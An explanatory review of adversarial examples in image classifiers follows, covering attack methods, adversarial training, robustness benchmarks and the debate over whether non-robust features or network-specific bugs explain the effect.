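# Why adversarial examples exist and why training on them helps: useful features or gradient regularisation

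## What are adversarial examples, and what do the two accounts of them claim?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a trained neural network misclassifies it, though a person sees no difference. A network that correctly labels a photograph as a cat may label it a truck, with high confidence, after the brightness of each pixel shifts by a few levels. Researchers have studied the effect in deep networks since 2013, mostly in image classifiers, and still disagree about its cause. On one account, the attacker alters real patterns in the data that predict the label but are easily disturbed. On the other, the network's output changes too sharply in response to small changes in its input. The two accounts also differ on why adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images, makes it much harder to attack.

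### The budget

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ship, frog and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network that classifies these images receives a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers. An image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the software usually divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The network computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets the network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label $y$ a high probability and large when it does not.

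Researchers make "slightly" precise by fixing a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm for measuring it. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. The attacker may then change all 3,072 values at once, raising or lowering each independently by up to 8 levels out of 255, about 3% of the full range.

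The ℓ2 norm instead measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, enough to shift every value by about 2.3 levels or a single value by 127. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The threat model consists of the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows about the network. The attacker may know the weights (a white-box attack) or see only the outputs (a black-box attack).

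### How an attacker finds the change

Most attacks use the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, a list of 3,072 derivatives, one for each value in the image. Each derivative gives how fast the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker uses this gradient to change the image while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights and keeps the image fixed.

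The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here the sign function replaces each derivative with +1 or −1, so every value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, no attack could do better, because each value would change the loss by its shift times its derivative, and FGSM makes each product as large as the budget allows.

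Real losses bend, and the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide a few brightness levels away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The index $t$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection back into the budget. In the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips any value that differs from its original by more than $\varepsilon$ to the nearest edge of the allowed range. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses typical defaults of 100 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Both methods also have a targeted form, in which the attacker picks a wrong label and lowers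 the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the right one.

### The early history

Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in their 2013 paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a slower optimisation routine to search for a small change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They also found that the altered images often transferred, meaning that other networks misclassified them too, including networks with a different architecture or different training images. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets of the input space that a test set almost never samples.

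A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, an attacker who moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, the score rises by about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 47 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, which has 49 times as many values. (Networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, so in practice the growth is slower than this.) No single pixel changes noticeably, but thousands of small effects add up because they all push the score in the same direction. They derived FGSM from this argument and used FGSM examples as extra training data in the same paper.

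Besides linearity, early explanations included overfitting and the high dimension of the input, according to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026). In 2017, Madry and colleagues introduced a practical defence by replacing the single FGSM step in training with PGD.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training, as Madry and colleagues framed it, minimises the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause:

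$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $D$ is the distribution of labelled images, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack. For each batch, the training loop runs a few steps of PGD on every image with the weights frozen, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Some versions also include clean images in the training.

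The extra gradient computations slow training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one. Partly for this reason, the attack used in training is often much weaker than the one used in the final test. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four robust ImageNet classifiers trained with only three PGD steps, and one of the test attacks ran for 100 steps.

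### Measuring robustness, and being fooled by the measurement

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A weak attack misses some failures, so robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit on the accuracy against the best possible one. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network can exceed 95% clean accuracy and have robust accuracy close to zero under PGD at 8/255.

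The danger is gradient masking, where a network looks robust only because its gradients give the attack no useful direction. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value coarsely. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to move in, even though the adversarial examples still exist. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) summarises how Athalye, Carlini and Wagner classified the causes in 2018: shattered gradients, as in the rounding example; random gradients, from a defence that behaves differently on each run; and gradients that vanish or explode. One of their remedies was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defence forwards but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient.

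AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is the standard suite of attacks. Its settings are fixed so that defenders cannot tune the test in their favour. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four main attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches and uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if the network gets it right under all four. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published defences and almost always measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

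Square Attack also provides a check on the gradients, because a black-box attack has less information than a white-box one and should do worse. If it does better, something is wrong with the gradients. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that black-box attacks beat white-box ones on two published defences, CAAA and SODEF. More steps and restarts alone lowered SODEF's accuracy under AutoAttack by roughly another 9 points.

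### How robust the best networks are

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and any stronger attack on record. In April 2026 its leading entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained this network partly on 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The second entry was the same network with an add-on called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA lowered it to 73.10%, below that of the network without the add-on. The leaderboard gives no reason for the drop, though gradient masking would produce a gain that disappears under BPDA. Wu, Song and colleagues report higher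 robust accuracy, 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), but they measured it themselves and it does not appear at the top of the leaderboard.

Results for ImageNet at 4/255 are less settled. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed RobustBench and reported 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy for its most robust ImageNet network. That network also uses the MeanSparse add-on, so the same caution applies. Reznik and colleagues report that a comparable network without it reached 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images. In 2024, Wang and colleagues claimed 71.0% for a billion-parameter network trained on more than a billion images, far more data than nearly all the ImageNet entries on the leaderboard used. According to Bunzel, the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. Progress may have slowed,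 or people may only have stopped submitting.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Across the 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's survey, adversarially trained networks scored on average 8.5 points lower than ordinary networks with the same architecture. Robust accuracy at one perturbation budget is also a poor guide to robust accuracy at larger ones. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network with PGD training had 46.95% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but 11.48% at 32/255, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing.

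The right ceiling for robust accuracy may not be 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that their network got wrong and found that people also failed on many of them. Even a budget of 8/255 can evidently make a tiny photograph unrecognisable to people, and such an image is not strictly an adversarial example. High robust accuracy also does not show that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two labels. On images generated using a given classifier, its label matched an individual person's choice about half the time, which is chance, while the majority choice of other people matched that person's choice about 86% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, and the classifiers did better than chance on images made for other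 pairs.

### Two questions and two accounts

Why adversarial examples exist and why training on them helps are separate questions, though discussions often combine them. The first is about an ordinarily trained network and its training data, and the second is about how a different training objective changes the weights. Adversarial training could help without removing the original cause of the vulnerability. If the cause were one network's random starting weights, flattening the function, so that small input changes affect the output less, would still help. If the cause were fragile patterns in the data, adversarial training might teach the network to ignore those patterns, or it might flatten the function and lose the patterns as a side effect. Robust accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

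The features account comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function of the input, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature, whether or not a person could see it. Some useful features are non-robust, meaning that an attacker can remove or reverse their correlation with the label while staying within the budget. On this account, adversarial examples exist because the data contain such features and networks rely on them. Adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar features. Adversarial training helps because relying on a non-robust feature raises the loss once an attacker can turn it against the label, so the network learns not to use it.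 Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example arises in this way.

The gradient account descends from the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. It holds that adversarial examples exist because the loss has a large input gradient near ordinary images, so small changes to thousands of pixel values add up to a large change in the output. The attacked directions need not carry information about the label. Adversarial training helps because, when the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is small, the worst-case loss is approximately the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the size of the input gradient, so a network that minimises the worst-case loss must keep that gradient small. On this view, adversarial training is a form of gradient regularisation, and adding a gradient penalty to the ordinary loss, without generating attacks during training, should achieve much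 of the same effect.

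## Can a network learn from adversarial changes alone?

Only the features account requires adversarial changes to carry information about the classes. To test whether they do, researchers can train a new network on images whose labels agree only with the adversarial changes, then test it on ordinary photographs. If the changes carry no such information, the network should do no better than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment in 2019, and their network did far better than guessing.

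### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for a problem with two classes, whose labels $y$ are +1 and −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a single number, shifted and scaled so that its mean over the data distribution $D$ is 0 and its variance is 1. How furry an image looks could be a feature, and so could the match between its pixels and a faint checkerboard. For a positive number $\rho$, a feature is ρ-useful if

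$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so its average measures how well the feature predicts the label. A feature with a negative average is just as informative, because $-f$ is useful.

The feature is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows to every image:

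$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here inf (for infimum) is the lowest value the attacker can reach on that image. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. The attacker can push its average below zero, so that on average it points to the wrong class. Robustness depends on the attacker's budget and the norm used to measure it, so the same feature can be robust at a small budget and non-robust at a larger one.

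Suppose a linear feature measures an image's position along one direction in pixel space, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the images along that direction. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon$ can move any image by $\varepsilon$ along the direction, which changes the feature by $\varepsilon/\sigma$. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the attack lowers the feature's usefulness from $\rho$ to $\rho - \varepsilon/\sigma$. For example, take two features that each have a usefulness of 0.4, and a budget of 0.5. The attack leaves a usefulness of 0.3 if the images vary a lot along the direction ($\sigma = 5$), but −0.6 if they vary little ($\sigma = 0.5$). So a non-robust feature of this kind is a direction along which images differ only slightly, but consistently by class. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions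 and an attacker who is penalised for larger changes. For a fixed total variance, the attacker can do least damage when the data vary equally in every direction.

Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the robust feature. In the simplest version of the model, the classifier adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and predicts the sign of the sum. The simplest loss is then

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \sum_f w_f\, \mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,].$$

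Each feature affects this loss only through its usefulness. Two equally useful features lower it by the same amount per unit of weight, even if an attacker could reverse one and barely change the other. The losses used in practice are more complicated, but they also average over unattacked images.

### The experiment on relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. They then chose a target class for each training photograph and used targeted PGD, with 100 steps and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to alter the photograph until the trained network classified it as the target. For example, a photograph of a cat with the target "deer" would still look like a cat to a person, but the new training set labelled it "deer". They trained a new network from random weights on the altered images alone, again in the ordinary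 way. They tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels, so the correct answer for a cat was "cat".

They chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target set, each image's target is drawn uniformly from all ten classes. About one image in ten keeps its correct label by chance, and overall the label is unrelated to the object in the original image. In the fixed-target set, the target is always the class listed after the image's true class. CIFAR-10 lists bird, cat, deer and dog in that order, so every bird is labelled "cat", every cat "deer" and every deer "dog".

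The fixed-target set is the harder test because the visible object in each image perfectly predicts the training label. A new network could easily fit the training set by recognising the animal and answering with the next class, but it would then get every ordinary test photograph wrong. It can score above chance on those photographs only by relying on what it learned from the adversarial changes.

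In their replies to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) consider an attack that exploits only a quirk of the original network. Suppose the original network gives a large weight to some function of the image that is uninformative for natural photographs. The attack changes that function so that it predicts the label in the relabelled set, and the new network learns to use it. The new network then fails on ordinary test photographs, where the function is still uninformative. Good test accuracy therefore requires changes that resemble real differences between the classes.

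The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on random targets and 43.7% after training on fixed targets. Ordinary training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. Ilyas and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs, in case years of reusing the CIFAR-10 test set had inflated these figures. Accuracy there was 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed targets.

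"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" repeats the experiment on restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into nine groups such as dog, bird and insect. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, accuracy was 87.9% for random targets and 64.4% for fixed targets, against 96.6% for ordinary training. These accuracies are higher than the CIFAR-10 ones but harder to interpret, because the groups are very unequal in size. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 underlying classes, so with equal numbers of test images per class, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Neither relabelled set encourages that answer, since random targets spread the labels evenly and fixed targets give the dog photographs a different label. Still, CIFAR-10 gives a clearer comparison because its ten classes are equal in size.

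A control experiment used an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one to generate the changes. Small changes rarely fool such a network, so on the features account, the changes it generates should contain few useful non-robust features. A new network trained on these changed images with fixed targets scored only 5.8% by the true labels. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the same network by the shifted labels, counting "deer" as the right answer for a cat, it got 65.5%, because it had learned to link each visible class to its shifted label. With changes from the ordinary network, the new network scored 43.7% by the true labels and 16.2% by the shifted ones.

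### Replications

Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in January 2026, also with a ResNet-50. They measured 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for fixed targets, against 94.1% for ordinary training. The random-target figure is almost the same as in 2019, while the fixed-target figure is 10 points lower.

An earlier replication, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), changed more of the setup. It ran the fixed-target version with a smaller network, ResNet-18, and attacks of only 10 steps. This run was a baseline for his own adversarial changes, which he designed not to transfer. A new network trained on those changes learned almost nothing about the true classes.

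| CIFAR-10 run | Budget | Random targets, true labels | Fixed targets, true labels | Fixed targets, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary source network | ℓ2, 0.5 | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, robust source network | ℓ2, 0.5 | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD | ℓ2, 2.5 | – | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | – | 23.7% | 40.4% |
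| Crawford and colleagues | not given | 62.0% | 33.4% | – |

The effect appears in every run with an ordinary source network. Even the 23.7% accuracy in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ run is hard to attribute to chance, because a network that followed the visible rule and spread its errors evenly over the other nine classes would have predicted the true class about 6.6% of the time.

It is much less clear how strongly networks favour the adversarial changes over the visible object. Engstrom and colleagues stress that their network followed the changes more often. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ run, the network followed the visible object more often, and in his ℓ2 run the margin was small, although his budget was five times theirs. The runs differ in network, norm, budget and attack length, so we can't tell from them which of these matters. Anyone claiming that networks favour non-robust features over robust ones ought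 to specify the set-up.

Nakkiran also noticed that someone who could alter training images imperceptibly could ruin a classifier without changing any labels. Shifting every label in the fixed-target set back by one class gives each photograph its correct label again, but leaves in place an invisible change that points to the next class. By symmetry, a network trained on this set will tend to answer with the class before the right one, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer. Based on the original figures, it would do so on 43.7% of test photographs.

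### Could robust features leak into the changes?

An attack changes an image in whatever direction lowers the loss for the target class, and some of that change may alter robust features. For example, an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane might also make the picture very slightly bluer. That tint would be far too weak to matter in a normal training set, but in the random-target set the visible content no longer predicts the label, so a network might be able to learn from the tint.

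Engstrom and colleagues explain this with a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because the attacker cannot come close to changing its sign. The label "cat" counts as +1 and "dog" as −1. With random labels, the attack moves cats labelled "cat" to 1.1 and cats labelled "dog" to 0.9, while dogs labelled "cat" move to −0.9 and dogs labelled "dog" to −1.1. The average product of feature and label is now 0.1, instead of the 0 it would be without the attack. A network can learn from that small correlation and then apply it to ordinary photographs, where the feature is strong. With fixed labels, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". The leak still adds 0.1 to the average product, but the original animal contributes −1, so the total is −0.9.

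In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much a network could learn this way. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10, which gave him ten linear features, one per class. He proved by direct calculation that these features were robust within an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set, using only those ten features as input. Its accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set.

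So robust features can explain part of the random-target result. Goh compares his 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% is the restricted ImageNet figure. The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, which makes the leak relatively larger, at about a quarter of the gain over guessing. This proportion is rough because the accuracies from different features do not simply add up. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, since a deep network might find robust features that a linear one misses. But the figure should also be discounted a little, because he proved robustness only to changes of 0.25, half the attack's budget, and a feature that is robust to a change of 0.25 may not be robust to one of 0.5.

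The robust-network control gives a similar impression. Changes made with an adversarially trained network should consist mainly of robust features, but with random targets they still led to 25.2% accuracy at the end of training, and accuracy had been higher earlier.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the point and reply that they designed the fixed-target set partly to address it. Goh's measurement of 6.81% supports them, because it is below the 10% that guessing would give. He concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target accuracy. The case for the features account should therefore rest on the fixed-target result of 43.7% and its replications, since the larger random-target numbers are weaker evidence than they look.

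### Is the new network just copying the old one?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different doubt by showing that a network can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial changes. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then had this network label all 50,000 training photographs and threw away those it labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on these alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

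Wallace then used a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to label the pictures in FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing. The labels made no sense to a person; a dress, for example, was labelled as an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits correctly, and 94.5% after Wallace adjusted the brightness and contrast statistics of the clothing pictures to match the digits.

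Wallace explains both results as distillation, which means training a new network to reproduce an old one's answers. Even the old network's wrong answers contain information about how it works, and the new network recovers some of it. He sees the relabelled-image experiment as a special case of distillation. If he is right, the new network generalises because it has partly rebuilt a good classifier, and we learn little from the experiment about adversarial changes in particular.

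Wallace illustrates the idea with 32 random points in a square, each with a random label. A small network memorises all 32. A second network, trained only on the first one's adversarial examples, then gives the original label for 23 of the 32 points, where guessing would average 16. No feature of the data could be useful, since the labels are random. For the same reason, the example cannot show generalisation. Wallace scored the second network on the points that the first had memorised, and neither network could do better than chance on new random points.

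Engstrom and colleagues answer that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. The new network must therefore be learning features from the original one, and Engstrom and colleagues treat "feature distillation" as another name for their own hypothesis. If the features in the adversarial changes were useless on natural photographs, copying them would not help the new network classify those photographs.

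They read Wallace's photographs the same way. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field as a frog. A new network trained on that label learns that green suggests "frog", which is often right. They also doubt that labels matching the old network's answers are always enough to reconstruct it. Milli and colleagues had earlier failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. A new network trained on Nakkiran's non-transferring changes also learned very little about the true classes, even though the labels matched the old network's answers.

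The reply seems to me stronger than the objection for the fixed-target set, for a reason that neither side spells out.

In Wallace's experiments, the old network chose the labels, so the labels carry the information about it. In the fixed-target set, the labels follow a rule set in advance, so all the information about the old network is in the adversarial changes. Without those changes, a new network would learn to answer with the next class and would get almost every test photograph wrong. Wallace is right that a network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial changes, but a network trained on the fixed-target set learns from the changes.

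His objection does limit the conclusion in another way. A new network that rebuilds part of the old one may also recover features that the attacker never reversed, so its test accuracy does not measure how much of the old network's performance depends on non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues also say they do not attribute adversarial examples to the dataset alone, since only certain architectures might be able to learn some useful features.

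### What theory adds

A very simple learner shows why training on adversarial changes can work. Take two equally common classes with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and $n$ training images $x_i$, centred so that their average is zero. The learner multiplies each image by its label and averages the results:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

It classifies a new image by the sign of $w \cdot x$. The most effective ℓ2 attack towards a target label $t_i$ adds $\delta_i = \varepsilon\, t_i\, w/\|w\|$, a faint copy of $w$ itself. In other words, the attack writes a small average of the training data into every image. If the same kind of learner now trains on the attacked images with the target labels, it obtains

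$$w' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i (x_i + \delta_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i x_i + \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|},$$

because $t_i^2 = 1$.

With random targets, the images in the remaining sum have random signs, so the sum's length shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A centred CIFAR-10 image has a length of roughly 14, so with 50,000 images the sum has a length of about 0.06, against 0.5 for the term from the attack. The new classifier therefore points in nearly the same direction as the old one. This happens whether or not $w \cdot x$ is a robust feature, and is a pure case of Goh's leakage.

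With fixed targets, every label flips, so $t_i = -y_i$ and the remaining sum equals $-w$. The result is

$$w' = \Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\|w\|} - 1\Big)\, w.$$

The new classifier gets the direction right only if $\varepsilon > \|w\|$. The feature is non-robust under the same condition, because before scaling, the average of $y \cdot (w \cdot x)$ over the training data is $\|w\|^2$, and the attack lowers it to $\|w\|^2 - \varepsilon\|w\|$, which is negative exactly when $\varepsilon > \|w\|$. For this learner, the fixed-target experiment therefore succeeds exactly when the feature is non-robust. The equivalence does not carry over directly to a deep network, which chooses among many features at once, but it explains why the fixed-target set is the one to trust.

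Simple models of this kind can be misleading about real data. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that a linear classifier for two Gaussian classes can reach perfect test accuracy after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, even when the attack effectively mislabels almost all the training data. The paper notes that nothing similar happens on CIFAR-10.

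Theorists have since obtained results for nonlinear networks. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves, for networks with one hidden layer, that several kinds of adversarial change contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise, including changes to only a few pixels. Under mild further conditions, a network trained on the changes learns the same decision boundary as it would from normal data, except in certain regions.

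This result requires the training samples to be mutually orthogonal, meaning that the product $x_i \cdot x_j$ is zero for every pair. Real photographs do not meet this requirement. A space with 3,072 dimensions has room for at most 3,072 mutually orthogonal images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same three researchers, removes this restriction. Its results hold for any data distribution but require a two-layer network with sufficiently many units in its hidden layer. Under that condition, a classifier trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on clean, correctly labelled data.

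In practice, the two make very different predictions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 32 points lower than with ordinary training when the targets are random, and more than 50 points lower when they are fixed. The theorems make it unsurprising that a network can learn from adversarial changes at all, but they do not predict how much a ResNet-50 will learn or explain why fixed-target accuracy varies from 24% to 44% across set-ups.

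## Are some adversarial examples only defects of one network?

The relabelled-image experiment shows that the changes PGD makes to photographs contain information about the classes. Other adversarial examples might contain no such information and work only because of an accident of one network's training, such as its random starting weights. These are called adversarial bugs. Researchers can look for them by testing whether adversarial examples transfer to other networks, because an example that depends on an accident of one network should not fool another.

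The features account predicts that adversarial examples will often transfer, since a change that reverses a useful pattern misleads every network that relies on it. A comparison of five architectures by Ilyas and colleagues supports this prediction. The more an architecture learned from a ResNet-50's adversarial changes, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The relationship also held when a transfer counted only if the second network gave the attacker's chosen label. But five architectures is a small sample, and the comparison doesn't show whether some adversarial examples use no shared patterns.

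### An attack that fools only one network

Nakkiran built such examples in 2019 by giving PGD a second goal. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the victim $f$, and ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting weights. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and target class $y'$, his attack takes small steps within the budget to lower

$$L(f, x, y') + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

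where $L(f, x, y)$ is the loss of network $f$ on image $x$ with label $y$. The first term falls as the victim becomes more confident in the wrong class, and the second falls as the other ten become more confident in the right one. For example, the blue tint that ordinary PGD might add when turning a dog into a plane would raise the second term, because the other ten networks have probably also learned that blue suggests a plane. The attack therefore favours changes that affect the victim alone.

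Nakkiran then trained a new ResNet-18, which was not used in the attack, and measured how often it gave the target label. He also repeated the fixed-target experiment with his altered images.

| Attack | Fools the victim | Fools a new network | Relabelled training, true labels | Relabelled training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
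| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fooled the victim almost as often as PGD did, but it almost never fooled the new network. His images also failed the relabelling test. The network trained on them learned to predict the class that comes after the visible one in the label order, and its accuracy on the true labels was 2.5% in the ℓ∞ run.

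The changes could still contain class information despite that failure. The second term favours any change that raises the other ten networks' confidence in the true class, so the attack may add dog features to a picture of a dog. In the fixed-target set, those features would agree with the visible dog and help the network learn the shifted rule. Random targets give a cleaner test, because neither the dog nor any added dog features then predict the label. Crawford and colleagues ran this version in 2026 with a ResNet-50. Accuracy on the true labels was 11.3%, barely above guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. This supports Nakkiran's conclusion that a change can fool one network nearly every time and contain almost nothing that helps another network recognise the target class.

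### Overfitting to black and white squares

Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which the data have no fragile pattern to exploit. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and starts as either all white, with every value +1, or all black, with every value −1. Random noise then shifts each value by up to 0.1. The label gives the colour, but 10% of the labels are wrong.

A classifier that adds up the pixel values identifies the colour of every image. It still does so if an attacker moves every value by almost 0.9, because white pixels stay above zero and black ones below it. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each value by 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is little more than one brightness level.

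The wrong labels make the network vulnerable. A mislabelled white image differs from a correctly labelled one only in its pixel noise, by at most 0.2 in any value. If a network fits both labels, its prediction must change somewhere on the line between the two images, so at least one of them lies within 0.1 of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The observed 0.01 is a tenth of that, so this argument explains only part of the effect. After one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was robust. Pixel noise is also necessary, because without it two white images with different labels would be identical and no network could fit both.

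The pixel noise does not predict the labels of new images, so it is not a useful feature. The network is vulnerable because it memorised chance patterns in its training set.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted both demonstrations. They replied to Nakkiran that they had never claimed features were the only cause, and that earlier theoretical work had already traced some adversarial examples to overfitting. Their thesis requires only that useful non-robust features exist, because a network that relies on them would stay vulnerable even if someone removed every bug. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer to other networks nor teach a new network about the classes, and their account predicts that these two properties go together. When they added his altered images to their comparison of five architectures, the new point fell on the same trend line.

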